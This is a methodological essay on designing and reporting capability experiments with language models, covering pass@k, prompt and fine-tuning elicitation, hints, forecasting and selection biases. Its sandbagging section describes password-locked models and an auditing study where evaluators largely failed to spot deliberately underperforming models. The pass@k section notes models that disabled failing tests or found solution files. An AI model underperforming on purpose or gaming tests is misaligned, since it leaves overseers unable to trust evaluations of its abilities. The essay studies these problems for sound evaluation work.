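Base accuracy shows what a model usually does under the conditions of the experiment. A model that misses the competence threshold may still solve the problems once in 20 attempts, or do well with a better prompt or a little training. Some methods of detecting this show that the model can do the task, meaning that it succeeds at least sometimes without being given the answer, while others show only that it could do the task after training or with help.

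An experimenter can use such evidence to explain a failed competence check or to design a better study, but the check still counts as failed. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts is still at floor if the main experiment allows only one attempt.

### Repeated attempts

The measure pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at an item succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

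pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of solving an item on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI popularized measuring the chance of at least one success in several attempts in 2021, when they tested Codex, a model that writes computer programs. Codex solved about 29% of their problems with one attempt at each and about 70% with 100 attempts at each.

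The formula applies to one item at a time. Two models can both succeed in 5% of their attempts and have very different pass@20 scores. If a model has a 5% chance on every item, 20 attempts will solve 64% of the items. A model that always solves one item in 20 and never solves the others will still solve only 5% of them after 20 attempts. The experimenter therefore has to run many attempts on each item.

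She also needs to estimate pass@20 correctly. The standard estimate is the chance that 20 attempts picked at random from all those she ran include at least one success. If 2 of 40 attempts at an item succeed, this is 1 − (20 × 19)/(40 × 39), or about 76%. Treating 5% as the true success rate gives 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and this method underestimates pass@20 on average.

Someone or something other than the model must decide whether an attempt succeeded. For code, this is usually a program that runs the model's solution on tests the model hasn't seen. The more attempts the model makes, the more likely this checker is to accept a wrong one. If it accepts 1% of wrong solutions, and the model makes 100 wrong attempts at an item, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one. Models also find loopholes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network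 of evaluation bodies in nine countries and the European Union, mentions models that disabled failing tests or found solution files in the test environment.

Pass@*k* doesn't show ability when the answer can be guessed. A model guessing at random has a 97% chance of getting a two-option item right at least once in five attempts, and a 99.7% chance with four options and 20 attempts. Even when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 99, 100 random guesses will include it 63% of the time. GPT-4o's single correct product in 6,000 attempts could also have been a guess. Pass@*k* works for answers that nobody could plausibly guess, such as a working program or a formal proof. For other answers, the checker has to examine the steps as well.

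An answer that passes a sound checker shows that the model can solve that item. It is weak evidence of what the model usually does, unless the study measures the model and the checker together. For example, a team that always generates 20 programs and keeps one that passes its tests could register pass@20 as its base accuracy.

Allowing several attempts per item also reduces the number of items needed. If an intervention halves the model's chance of success per attempt from 5% to 2.5%, pass@20 falls from 64% to 40%. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting that fall takes about 62 items per condition, compared with about 900 when the model gets one attempt per item. The total number of attempts per condition rises from about 900 to about 1,240, but good items are often harder to get than computing time. The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult, and a mixture of easy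 and impossible items would require more.

The registration has to fix *k*, because a researcher who chooses it afterwards can make almost any model look competent. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to state how they combined the attempts, since the average over 20 attempts, the majority answer and pass@20 measure different things.

### Better prompts, examples and tools

Small changes to a prompt can change accuracy more than most interventions do. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 2023 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which prompt formatting alone changed the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Those models are old and the figure is an extreme, but it shows that a low score with one prompt is weak evidence that a task is beyond a model's ability.

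Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to typical inputs for the task, and possesses it if it would respond well with some reasonable prompt. In their example of translating single words from French into English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French-English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability under test.

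One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model has an ability. Failed prompts can't show that the ability is absent, because another prompt might work, so an experimenter who finds no working prompt can only report how hard she looked for one.

Tools raise the same question as the dictionary. A model that multiplies large numbers by running a short program can write the program, but a researcher studying mental arithmetic has learned nothing about that skill. The same tool may be reasonable in a study of solving engineering problems.

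Evaluation institutes have begun to standardise this work. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolds, which are programs that guide a model through repeated rounds of work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to 20 times more training compute. Its checklist includes a baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers report attempts that didn't help so that colleagues don't repeat them.

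A prompt chosen by such a search needs a final score on fresh items, and NAAIMES calls the failure to use them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, the guide suggests three sets with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of two to five items, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set with 70% to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
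- an evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished.

These proportions leave few items for a competence check. With 200 items, the evaluation set would have 40 to 60. A model that got 32 of 40 right would have a Wilson interval from 65% to about 90%, so the result couldn't show that its accuracy is above a 70% threshold. NAAIMES says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets matters more. For a competence check, the experimenter should calculate the size of the evaluation set first and use the remaining items for tuning.

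NAAIMES also distinguishes between two reasons for testing. To find out which model does better with a particular prompt, the evaluator gives every model that prompt. To find out what each model is capable of, she may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model can hold another back. In both cases, she must score every model the same way.

Before she spends days on prompts, she should check that she is running the model properly. A provider may serve a compressed version, or a software error may put the input in the wrong format. NAAIMES recommends running the exploratory items and comparing the results with published scores. If the gap is large, she should look for a fault in the setup.

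If the main experiment uses the improved prompt and the model passes a new check with it, the experimenter can claim that the model usually does the task under that prompt. If she used the improved prompt only to investigate a failure, she can claim that the model is able to do the task, but the main experiment under the old prompt remains uninformative.

### Training on a few solutions

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. It can bring out an ability that no known prompt reveals, but it can also teach the model a new one. To find out how well fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, an experimenter needs models that she knows have them.

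Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on examples that showed a good answer when the prompt contained a password and the answer of a weaker model, such as Pythia-1B, when it didn't. The trained models did the task well with the password and badly without it. Someone who doesn't know the password sees only low accuracy, but the researchers can test any method of recovering the ability by comparing the resulting score with the models' score with the password.

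They tried this on writing code, solving mathematics problems, criticising faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions did little better than four. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

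Training on poor solutions recovered less of the locked models' ability, however many solutions there were. When the training examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed well below their own performance with the password. If few people can do a task, an experimenter may have no better examples to train on, and then poor performance after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

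If she has no solutions but can mark answers automatically, she can train the model on its own successful attempts. In one version, the model makes 640 attempts per round, and the researchers train it on the best 64 before the next round. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered most of the performance on code and critiques, if the locked models were right often enough at the start. In mathematics, the models that imitated Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to learn much from. Measuring pass@*k* beforehand would show whether there are any successes to train on.

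How easily an ability can be recovered also depends on how it came to be hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models with the password from the start, instead of adding it to a finished model. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data. They warn that abilities hidden for natural reasons may be harder to recover than the ones they hid.

Fine-tuning produces a different model. If the experimenter uses it in the main experiment, she needs to check its competence on new items, and her conclusions apply to the fine-tuned model. If she keeps studying the original model, the fine-tuning result can only help explain why the original failed.

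### Recovery or new learning

The amount of information a model takes from its training examples may show whether it already had the ability. A higher score after training doesn't show this, because two models can start at chance and finish with the same accuracy even if training only elicited an existing ability in one and taught the ability to the other.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, the answer costs one bit, and at 25% it costs two. In general, the cost is −log₂ of the probability. The researchers record the cost of each training answer just before the model trains on it, add up the costs of all *n* answers, and subtract what *n* new answers would cost after training:

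EDL = (total cost of the training answers) − *n* × (average cost of a new answer after training)

Excess description length (EDL) measures how much useful information a model has absorbed in training. Suppose two models train on 100 two-option items. Both begin by guessing, which takes one bit per answer, and end at 0.1 bits per answer, which corresponds to giving the right option a probability of about 93%. At that final rate, 100 answers would take 10 bits, and the EDL is the number of bits used beyond that. The first model reaches the final rate after two examples, so its training answers take 2 × 1 + 98 × 0.1 = 11.8 bits and its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples, so its answers take about 55 bits and its EDL is about 45 bits. Both models reach the same final score, but the first probably had the ability before training.

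As a control, the experimenter can replace the answers with random ones. The model may memorise them, but that won't help it with new items, so the expected EDL is zero. She also has to separate format from ability, because early in training a model may absorb many bits by learning to begin with "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the part of the text that contains the answer. The result also depends on the training procedure, so she should use the same one for every model she compares.

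*Excess Description Length* works mainly with simple mathematical cases. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several families of language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes took only a single example.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts parameters instead of bits. Fine-tuning normally adjusts millions or billions of parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them, chosen at random, closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill, which suggests that much of the improvement came from abilities the models already had. The paper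 presents this as a possible way to tell whether fine-tuning taught a new skill or brought out an existing one, not as an established test.

Neither approach has a cut-off that an experimenter could register today. A small amount of information can also mean that the new rule was simple. A model that learns from one example that an invented symbol means "add" has learned something new, though it already knew how to add. For comparison, the experimenter could run the same training on a task of similar length that the model can't have seen before, such as one with invented rules, and check whether the model needs much more data to learn it.

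She should also test how much of the gain depends on the quality of the solutions. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. A gain of a few points after training on good solutions could therefore have little to do with their quality.

### When a model withholds effort

A model may also score low because its training leads it to do worse on certain tests than it could. Researchers call this sandbagging, whether the poor result comes from the model's reasoning or is simply a learned response. The password-locked models are an artificial example of sandbagging.

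In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team had to classify each as normal or underperforming. With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the evaluators classified only one correctly. They suspected all three normal models and missed one that was underperforming. With a further 80 hours and permission to train, they got two right, fewer than the three they would have got by calling every model normal.

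Reading the models' answers and trying different prompts misled the evaluators. Better prompts often helped the normal models as much as the underperforming ones, and even irrelevant text sometimes raised scores. Examining the models' internal states was more promising but also produced false alarms.

Training was the most useful method. Training on one correct solution from the same test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, although the evaluators ran out of time to try it on one of them and Taylor and colleagues confirmed the result afterwards. The same training also raised the scores of some normal models by about 10 points. Training could also exaggerate a hidden ability, as when one underperforming model gained about 35 points on a test where its known underperformance was only 13 points. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% after training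 on one winning game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

Removing underperformance is therefore easier than proving that it was there. The study involved five models and one team of evaluators in its final round, too few to estimate how often evaluators would succeed. The researchers had also trained the models to underperform, and a model that came to do so in some other way might be easier or harder to catch. In 2025, they thought the models of the time would probably not escape basic monitoring.

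This problem has little practical effect on an ordinary capability experiment. As with refusals, the low score still counts as a failed competence check, but the experimenter should avoid writing that the model lacks the ability. The problem is much more serious for evaluators who want to show that a model is not dangerous, because their conclusion depends on the low score reflecting the model's actual ability.

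### Hints

Another way to study a failure is to measure how much help the model needs before it succeeds. Google DeepMind did this in agent evaluations it published in 2024, in which models had to carry out long tasks on a computer. At each step, a human expert could choose the best of several actions the model proposed, so the researchers could learn even from tasks that the model never finished by itself.

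Information theory gives a rough measure of how much it helps a model when someone chooses among its proposals. Choosing one of eight proposals supplies at most three bits, so five such choices supply at most 15 bits. A model choosing at random among the same proposals would get all five right about once in 33,000 attempts. A model that needs only one such choice is much closer to doing the task unaided, since it would succeed about one time in eight by choosing at random.

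For a reasoning task, the experimenter can write a series of hints, each giving away more of the solution. In the earlier problem "A = 14 + B, B = 23 + C, C = 31 + 12", she could first tell the model to start with the equation that contains only numbers. If it still fails, she can give it C = 43, and then B = 66. A model that succeeds after the first hint can do the arithmetic but didn't find the right order. If it needs the last hint, it has shown only that it can add 14 and 66. Component checks would also reveal a faulty step, but they wouldn't show whether a reminder is enough to fix it.

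Hints can give the answer away. If a question has only two options, "look again at your choice" may be enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one, because it suggests that the other option is correct. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 99, a hint that it is even only raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%. Before the experiment, the researcher can give the model each hint without the rest of the problem. If the model still finds the answer, the hint is too strong.

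Each hint also gives the model another attempt. To separate the effect of the help from that of trying again, the experimenter should randomly assign items to levels of help and allow one attempt per item, or compare each hint with a plain request to try again. She should preregister the wording and order of the hints, because an expert who makes them up during the run will tend to supply exactly what the model is missing.

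Success with a hint suggests that a model can do the task with that much help. If the experimenter then adds the hint to every item's prompt, the model needs a new competence check, as it would after any change of prompt.

### Predictions from other tasks

An experimenter who has no items yet, or who can do only a few runs, can try to predict accuracy from the model's results on other tasks. The prediction is better when the tasks are similar, but even similar tasks can give different results. In AllocBench, models budgeted well with coloured balls but badly when they had to write code.

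Item response theory makes the prediction from two numbers, the model's ability *θ* and the item's difficulty *b*. With a chance level *c*, a simple version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

When ability equals difficulty and guessing is impossible, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. If the items have two options, guessing raises these figures to 87% and 63%. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from the answers of many models to many items.

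Once experimenters know how difficult each item is, they can replace a long test with a few well-chosen items. Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues reported in 2024 that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on the 14,000 questions of MMLU, with an average error of about two percentage points. This works for an established benchmark, but the difficulty of new items is unknown until several other models have answered them, and by then the experimenter could usually have tested her own model too. The simple version of this method also assumes that one number describes a model's ability, which is false for a model that is good at algebra but poor at keeping track of objects.

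A profile of task demands uses several numbers instead of one. In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues described 18 scales for what a question requires, such as particular kinds of knowledge or reasoning. In practice, a language model with written instructions rates each question on every scale. Researchers then use the results of the model being tested on thousands of rated questions to find the level on each scale at which it begins to fail, and they can compare those levels with the demands of a new question.

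The group reported about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would answer individual questions correctly. That figure should be compared with a baseline, because always predicting success would be just as accurate for a model that answers 88% of the questions correctly. An experimenter may find the profile more useful for diagnosis than for prediction, since it can show that the new items demand much more of one skill than the model has shown elsewhere.

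Forecasts can also start from a written description alone. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published results, mostly for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, they wrote a description of the task, data, prompt and scoring that left out the dataset's name and any results. They then asked language models to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

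| Forecaster | Results to predict | Average error in points | Error from always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,523 results from 2025 | 14.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | The same 1,523 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Seven researchers | 140 accuracy scores | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | The same 140 | 13.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 79 results from newly released papers | 14.0 | 25.5 |

The comparison with people is small, because the seven researchers (six graduate students and a professor) made only 20 forecasts each. The test on new papers is the best protection against memorised results, because Park and colleagues made the forecasts before search engines had indexed the papers. The error on these papers was about the same as on the larger set. When GPT-5 expressed high confidence, its average error fell to as little as 9.9 points.

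An error of 14.6 points is too large for a competence check. If the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, a task forecast at 80% will have a true accuracy below 70% about 29% of the time. Even with an average error of 9.9 points, the figure is about 21%. The forecasts may also be worse for new models with few published results. Errors were slightly larger for GPT-4o than for the older GPT-4, at 15.2 points against 13.9.

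Forecasting can help an experimenter choose among draft designs before she has written any items. If the forecast is 35% for four-step problems and 80% for two-step problems, she would do well to start the pilot with two-step problems. Park and colleagues don't propose forecasting as a replacement for testing.

### Which claim each method supports

The table assumes that the experimenter has used new items and fixed the procedure in advance.

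| Method | Claim that a good result supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy above the competence threshold | The model usually does the task under the tested conditions | Shortcuts and lucky guesses |
| pass@*k* with an independent checker | The model can do the task, and usually does if the study always allows *k* attempts | Guessable answers and mistakes by the checker |
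| A better prompt or worked examples | The model can do the task, and usually does if the main experiment uses the same prompt | The prompt may supply the ability |
| Tools | The model can do the task with the tool | The tool may do the part under study |
| Fine-tuning on one or a few solutions | The model could be brought to do the task, and probably had most of the ability already | A simple rule is quick to learn |
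| Fine-tuning on many solutions | The model could be brought to do the task | The training may have taught the ability |
| Hints | The model could be brought to do the task with that much help | The hint may give away the answer |
| Item response theory or a demand profile | The model will probably do the task at about the predicted rate | The new task may need something the old ones did not |
| A forecast from a description | The task is probably about the right difficulty for a pilot | Average errors of 10 to 15 points |

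## Analysing and reporting results after the check

After a competence check, the experimenter analyses only the models, tasks or items that passed. They passed partly through ability and partly through luck, and the luck will not carry over to the next test.

### Why selected scores fall back

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% on each of 20 kinds of problem. The experimenter tests it on 20 items of each kind and keeps the kinds on which it gets at least 16 right. About five kinds will pass, with an average score of 83%. She then deletes the model's written reasoning, which in this example makes no difference, and tests those five kinds again. The model scores about 70%, so deleting the reasoning appears to have lowered its accuracy by 13 points.

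This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for its extreme scores tends to score closer to the average next time. Measuring base accuracy again on new items removes the false drop, because that accuracy will also be about 70%.

In practice, some kinds of problem really are easier than others, so part of a high score is genuine. The expected true accuracy of a kind that scored *s* is roughly

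*m* + *r*(*s* − *m*)

Here *m* is the average accuracy over all kinds, and *r* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between kinds. If true accuracy varies around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, *r* is 0.5 with 20 items per kind, and a kind that scored 90% has an expected true accuracy of 80%. With 80 items per kind, *r* is 0.8 and the expected accuracy is 86%. A longer check reduces the inflation, but removing it requires new data.

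*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) shows how such false drops can arise in a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. Each combination of agent setup and task had at most three runs per condition. In 259 combinations, the agent passed every run without skills, so skills could not raise its score, and one failure in three runs with them looked like a 33-point drop. Scores fell in 66 of these combinations, but no task had a statistically significant drop overall.

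They also examined a rule that decides from an agent's score without skills whether to give it the skills. In the existing logs, the rule seemed to raise scores by 2 to 3 points. But when they shuffled the labels of the two conditions, which removes any real effect of the skills, the rule still seemed to raise scores by 4 to 7 points. On held-out runs, it did not significantly improve scores. An experimenter can test her analysis the same way, by shuffling the condition labels many times and repeating every step, including the selection. If an effect still appears on average, the analysis is creating it.

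Selecting items with low scores creates a false improvement instead. When *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of models, accuracy mostly rose on items where the first version had scored low and mostly fell on items where it had scored high. The paper attributes this pattern to regression to the mean, but not the changes by subject, which differed between model families. An experimenter who keeps only the hardest items to avoid a ceiling effect therefore needs fresh data too. If she has few items, she can use one half to choose which kinds of problem to keep and the other half to measure performance on them, then swap the halves and average the results.

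### Keeping only correct answers

Studies of whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, often analyse only correctly answered items. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this standard practice. They corrupted one reasoning step at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell. They used only samples with correct final answers so that failures at the task would not affect the measure.

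Restricting the analysis to problems the model answered correctly is sensible, but it changes the question from whether the model depends on its reasoning to whether it does so when it succeeds. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the difference on arithmetic problems. They changed one step of a calculation and used a program to work out what the answer should become, so they could tell whether a model responded appropriately even if its original answer had been wrong. On 1,000 problems, GLM-5.3 had a response rate 7.4 points higher on the problems it had answered correctly than on all of them. The other three models tested also had higher rates on the problems they had answered correctly.

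Pan and Pan express the gap as the covariance between responding appropriately and answering correctly, divided by accuracy. An equivalent form is easier to use:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (rate on correct items − rate on wrong items)

If a model answers 80% of items correctly and responds appropriately on 75% of those but on only 50% of the others, dropping the wrong answers raises the result by 0.2 × 25, or 5 points. This shift can never exceed the model's error rate, so at 95% accuracy it is at most 5 points. A high competence threshold therefore limits this distortion as well.

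A comparison between two conditions can be misleading even if each score is accurate for its own items. Suppose an experimenter compares two prompts on 100 easy and 100 hard problems. Deleting the reasoning changes the model's answer on 20% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones with either prompt, whether or not the original answer was right. The model solves every easy problem with both prompts, but it solves 80 hard problems with prompt A and only 20 of those 80 with prompt B.

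| Items analysed | Answers that change, prompt A | Answers that change, prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 40% | 40% |
| Those the model solved with that prompt | 38% (of 180) | 27% (of 120) |
| Those it solved with both prompts | 27% (of 120) | 27% (of 120) |

Only the middle row suggests that the model depends more on its reasoning when given prompt A. The difference comes entirely from the additional hard problems it solved with that prompt.

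Using the same items for every condition removes this error. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) does this when measuring how many initially correct answers stay correct over eight presentations of a question. It compares models on the questions they all got right at first, but cautions that this does not make the models equally capable. This shared set also over-represents easy questions, which is why the table's last row gives 27% rather than 40%.

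It is usually better to make the result for all items the main one and report the result for the selected items alongside it. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests grammar with common and rare words, reports both results for a different filter, based on native speakers' judgements. For the kinds of sentence on which models had done worse with rarer words, accuracy fell by 6.7 points from common to very rare words across all the pairs that people had judged. The fall was 4.2 points on the pairs where at least two of three native speakers supported the intended answer. With both figures, readers can see that unclear sentences may explain part of the decline, but not all of it.

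Sometimes the outcome is meaningless for an item that fails the check. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to judge their own earlier outputs, and some tests required the model to have answered the original question correctly. They drew the questions before running any model and logged any that failed a requirement without replacing them. They describe their scores as "conditional on scoring eligibility" and warn that the requirements may exclude harder questions, and different questions for different models.

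### What the check changed in CogBattery

Hou and colleagues compared models with people on CogBattery's 13 tasks, all converted to text, to see which differences remained when they included only the models that passed each task's check. The table shows seven of these differences in percentage points (models minus people). An asterisk marks differences whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Task | Measure | Gap, all 54 models | Models that passed | Gap among them |
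|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-back | False alarms on ordinary non-matching letters | +25.7 | 32 | +26.6 |
| Stroop | Extra errors when a word conflicts with its colour label | +32.0 | 51 | +34.8 |
| Flanker | Extra errors when the symbols around the central one conflict with it | +6.5* | 18 | +31.9 |
| Operation span | Letters recalled in the right position after judging equations | −18.2 | 33 | +6.6* |
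| Word recognition | Extra false alarms on words related to a studied list | −29.3 | 21 | −5.8* |
| False belief | Accuracy on stories about someone with a mistaken belief | −21.0 | 49 | −14.9 |
| Confidence | Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | −14.1 | 30 | −10.8 |

The operation span and word recognition gaps were no longer reliable among models that passed. In word recognition, models as a group had seemed less susceptible than people to related words. Presumably many of them could not tell studied words from new ones, so related words had little extra effect on them.

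On the flanker task, a reliable gap in errors between trials on which the symbols conflict and trials on which they agree appeared only among the models that passed the check. A model that guesses makes about as many errors on both kinds of trial, so including the 36 models that failed could have hidden the effect. But the check used trials on which the symbols agree, and a model can pass those by reading the wrong symbol. Some of the 32-point gap may therefore come from models that could not identify which symbol to report.

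The false alarms in the 2-back task need even more caution. A model could pass by saying "match" only slightly more often for matching letters than for others. Balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between those two rates. For example, with 200 matches and 600 non-matches, a model that says "match" for 46% of the matches and 38% of the non-matches passes with a balanced accuracy of 54%. This is how 19 of the 32 passing models could score below 60%. The three that reached 80% were the only models in the study that reasoned before answering. The result therefore shows that false alarms are common among models that barely do the task, but it does not show whether competent models make them.

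In 11 of the 13 tasks, some trials were used for both the check and the outcome, which could have inflated or hidden the gaps. Hou and colleagues therefore also built checks from separate trials. With these checks, the flanker gap was 34.1 to 35.2 points and the operation span gap was 5.7 to 7.0, both close to the figures in the table. The confidence gap ranged from 6.1 to 14.0 points depending on the check, so its size is less certain than its direction. Sharing trials seems not to have produced these results, but the separate checks were needed to find that out.

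Passing the check also does not guarantee that a second measure works. In one task, models classified strings of letters by a hidden grammar and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 24 models that classified better than chance, 15 always made the same bet. When Hou and colleagues replaced the amounts with the letters A and B and swapped which amount each letter stood for, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. For most of these models, the bets reflected a preference for a label more than confidence in the answer.

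All these comparisons are limited because Hou and colleagues chose the main measure for each task after seeing initial results and did not test people on the text versions. Without that human test, the gaps also include the effect of adapting the tasks.

### Counting the candidates that failed

Suppose a registration lists 12 candidates, such as combinations of model and task, and five pass the check. Their p-values in the main test are 0.004, 0.011, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. The experimenter could give the seven failures a p-value of 1, as Shan did when her eligible candidates fell from 12 to six. Holm's method then multiplies the smallest p-value by 12 and the next by 11, giving 0.048 and 0.12, so one candidate is significant. If the experimenter counts only the five that passed, the same two p-values become 0.02 and 0.044, and both candidates are significant.

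Counting only five is defensible if she registered the check and used separate items for it, because luck in the check then doesn't affect luck in the main test. Otherwise she should count all 12. The plan should state which count she will use, since once she has seen the p-values she will know which one helps her.

Readers also need to know what was excluded and why. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) registered 21 models, each accessed through a specific provider. Six failed checks set in advance, and the researchers did not replace them. The other 15 completed the study, but the researchers left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the main analysis and reported its scores separately, because about a third of its answers broke off mid-sentence. Its rank could have been anywhere from sixth to fifteenth.

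Şenol and colleagues also leave a score blank when they cannot calculate it. One of their measures compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer. A model that answers no questions has no such score, and recording its error as zero would make it look perfectly calibrated.

### A verdict for insufficient data

A registration that allows only "supported" and "not supported" will put a failed check, a tiny sample and a precise null result under the same heading. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents, registered three verdicts based on the 95% interval for each effect:

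- "Supported" means that the interval excludes zero effect in the predicted direction.
- "Refuted" means that the whole interval lies inside an equivalence band, a range of effects fixed in advance as too small to matter.
- "Inconclusive" covers everything else, including cases where every pair of results is tied.

The study gives no verdict with fewer than 20 observations. Such a minimum rules out the worst cases, but the experimenter should also calculate whether her sample could produce each verdict. Suppose her equivalence band is ten points either way and accuracy is 80% in both conditions. With 100 separate items per condition, the interval extends about 11 points to each side, so she could not reach "refuted" even if the two scores were identical. She needs about 340 items per condition to have an 80% chance of reaching it when there is no effect.

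The verdict can also include the reason a result was inconclusive. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reserves "clean negative" for cases where the measuring instrument worked and the predictions clearly failed. Any result that is neither a clean negative nor a pass is labelled "cap", and the researchers must state which check prevented a conclusion and what would fix the problem. They registered and ran their capability check before registering the main experiment, so a failed check would have stopped them early.

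For the experiment on deleted reasoning, a registered clause could read: "If no model passes the competence check, or fewer than 150 of 200 items per condition yield a usable answer, the verdict is 'insufficient data'. We report the scores but draw no conclusion about reasoning." The 150-item threshold should count usable answers, not correct ones, because deleting the reasoning may lower the number of correct answers.

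### What a null result needs

A null result is informative only if the model is competent at the task, the instrument is sensitive, and the sample is large enough to exclude effects that matter. The competence check does not test the instrument. For example, Gemma passed Sion's check, but the decoder was too unreliable for its failure to be strong evidence.

A positive control checks whether an analysis can detect an effect that is known to be present. Hou and colleagues ran one after finding that their grouping of tasks, such as working memory or social reasoning, did not reliably help predict the scores of new model families. About 15% of random groupings did at least as well. They then simulated 100 sets of scores with groups about as distinct as in one sample of people. In 97 of the sets, at most 5% of random groupings did as well as the real one, so that comparison would probably have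 detected groups of this strength. Another criterion, whether the interval for the improvement excluded zero, detected them in only 26 sets, so a null result on that criterion alone would have been weak evidence against such groups.

For the experiment on deleted reasoning, the control could be a set of long calculations that the model is known to get wrong without written steps. If deleting the reasoning does not lower accuracy on these calculations, the deletion or the scoring is faulty.

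*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (Panossian, 2026) reports a null result without a positive control and examines what else might explain it. The study presented five short accounts based on psychological theories, either as connected prose or as labelled instructions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 turned each account into a program of 11 equations, and the study tested whether the labelled format made the two models' programs behave more alike. Sixteen random bits from a public source decided which of two slots in each block of the experiment got which format, so the sample size for the statistical tests was 16, even though the models wrote 320 programs.

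When the analysis changed one input of the programs at a time, the format had no detectable effect. The smallest of ten p-values was 0.059. Panossian checked two ways in which a floor could have produced this:

- The main measure divides by the total distance between programs, and the analysis substitutes zero when that distance is almost nothing. Many substitutions would have created a null result, but there were none.
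- The programs might not have reacted to the changed inputs. In 60 of 64 audits, at least one required reaction was missing. The failures were concentrated in one account, which fell short in 51 audits, while another fell short in only five. No account fell short in all of them, so Panossian rejects a floor across the whole study.

A partial floor effect still seems likely, because between 68% and 96% of all recorded reactions, depending on the output, were exactly zero. This left little behaviour for the format to change.

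Panossian could not rule out a problem with how the analysis matched the two models' programs. In most blocks, too few matches were mutual, and more than one program could be matched to the same counterpart. If the matching was poor, the analysis could have missed a real increase in similarity. A positive control would have tested this, for example by altering some programs to resemble each other by a known amount and running them through the same analysis.

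The same weakness applies to the study's one striking positive result. When the analysis changed two inputs at once, the labelled format brought the programs closer together, with p = 0.00125, below the threshold of 0.0025 that Panossian had registered for all 20 tests. But the estimated effect was 0.52 on one scale and 0.07 on another, and the plan required at least 0.15 on both, so Panossian reported "not supported".

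The registered verdicts were "invalid", "not supported" and "supported", and "invalid" covered only faults in running the study, such as missing data. A properly run study would therefore get "not supported" both when there was no effect and when the instrument was too insensitive to detect one. A separate verdict for a failed positive control would have distinguished the two cases.

### A reporting checklist

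A report on a capability experiment should include:

1. The registration, its date, what the researchers had already seen by then, and every deviation from it.
2. Every model, prompt, level and candidate they screened, in order, with its score and the reason for any exclusion.
3. The competence threshold, the reason for choosing it, the chance level, and the number of items in the check.
4. Whether the check and the outcome share any items and, if they do, the result on separate items.
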